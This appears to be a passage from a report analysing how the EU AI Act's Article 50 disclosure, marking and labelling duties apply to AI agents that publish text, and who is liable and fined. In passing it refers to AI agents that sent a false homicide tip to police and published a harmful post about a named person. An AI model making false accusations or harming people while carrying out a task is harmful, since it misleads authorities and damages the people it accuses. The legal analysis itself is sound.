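The table shows how the duties would probably apply to different publishing actions by agents in the EU. It assumes that the provider follows the code and that the operator uses the agent professionally.

| Publishing action | Must the agent say it is an AI? | Does the text need a hidden mark? | Does it need a public-interest label? |
|---|---|---|---|
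| Six-paragraph email to a stranger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three-sentence tip through a police form | Probably | No, too short | No |
| Long, unreviewed article on an election | Only if the agent also deals with readers | Yes | Yes |
| The same article after a proper review | Only if the agent also deals with readers | Yes | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| Short public reply about a news story | Yes | No, too short | Yes, unless reviewed |
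| Message that only other agents read | No | No | No |

Police tip forms are also a difficult case for hidden marks. The European Commission exempts an agent's browser actions from marking if people aren't meant to see them directly, but a detective is meant to read the text of a tip. The more natural reading of the exemption is that it covers the agent's click but not the text, at least if the text is long enough.

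As a result, an article may be unlabelled because a person wrote it, because an editor checked the AI's text, because the subject is not of public interest, or because the publisher broke the law. A reader who assumes that unlabelled text was written or checked by a person will sometimes be wrong. This risk could grow if labels become common, because readers may come to expect them on all AI text.

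A label's design affects whether people notice it. The EU offers three free icons: one for AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that readers can open for more information. Freshfields reports that in user tests across several EU countries, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were much easier to notice and understand. But readers who notice a label might still distrust an accurate storm warning because of it, or believe a false one despite it. The Commission also warns that people may stop paying attention to notices they see too often.

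### Who answers for an agent's text

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not directly to the models inside them. This matters for agents because an operator may get the model from one company and the software that turns it into an agent from another.

Sage built and ran the AI Village's agents, so it would probably count as both provider and deployer. The duty to make the agents identify themselves would then fall on Sage, not Anthropic. In the test that led to the false homicide tip, Anthropic had both roles. Someone who uses ChatGPT as OpenAI supplies it is only a deployer, and OpenAI is the provider.

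MJ Rathbun is much harder to classify. OpenClaw is free software, and the European Commission applies Article 50 to free AI systems but not to components that someone else has to assemble into a system. If OpenClaw is only a component, the agent's provider may be the person who assembled it.

That person may also have been a hobbyist. People who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity" have none of a deployer's duties. In June, Garina (2026) reported in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the draft guidelines might still require individuals to label public deepfakes on matters of public interest. The final version instead exempts deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. A hobbyist's agent could therefore publish an unreviewed article about an election without a public-interest label. However, the exemption covers only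 a deployer's duties, so a hobbyist who counted as a provider might still have to make the agent identify itself.

Hiring an outside firm can also change who is responsible. A company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. If a drug company paid a public relations firm for favourable articles and left the method to the firm, the labelling duty would fall on the firm. An employee who runs an agent under their employer's instructions isn't a separate deployer, so the employer remains responsible.

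Websites that only host other people's text, as GitHub, X and Wikipedia often do, have no labelling duty under the AI Act, but the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to process reports of illegal content.

There are reasonable arguments for holding the agent's operator, its provider or the host responsible. The operator chooses the agent's task and permissions, and can often read a message before it goes out. That makes the operator the natural choice to answer for a false claim, but operators may be anonymous or have no money. The provider is easier to find and can build disclosure into every copy of its product, but it usually doesn't know whether a particular claim is true. The host can remove a false post even if nobody can find the operator, but often only after people have read it.

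The AI Act divides duties between providers and operators broadly along these differences. Providers must build in identification and marks, which they can do without knowing any of the facts in a message. Operators must label or review particular texts, which requires knowing what the texts are for.

The division is less clear when someone removes a mark. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, asks who would be liable if someone stripped the mark from a deepfake and spread the deepfake widely, even though the provider's marking technique was robust. The provider could argue that it met the standard, and the platform could argue that it only hosted the file. The problem is simpler and probably more common with plain text, because a short message may never have had a mark.

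### Fines and false statements

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. The limit would therefore be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €6,000 for a small news site with a turnover of €200,000. A €6,000 fine may not deter a site that can publish hundreds of articles without paying reporters.

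National authorities enforce most of these rules, but the EU's AI Office supervises providers that build systems on their own models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including the recipient of an unlabelled email. The complaint would be about the missing disclosure, and a fine would not correct a false claim in the email or compensate the person it harmed.

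Responsibility for a false statement depends on other laws, such as those on defamation or misleading advertising, and complying with Article 50 doesn't make a text lawful under them. The European Commission also states that a label should not influence a decision about whether content is illegal, so an operator can't expect an AI label to excuse a false accusation.

Someone in Shambaugh's position in the EU could report the post to the site's host if it was illegal, and complain to an authority if the agent had failed to identify itself. But to bring a claim against the operator, they would first have to find out who the operator was. Having agents name the person they act for, as the Commission expects, would help more than any watermark, provided the operator hadn't removed the name or given a false one.
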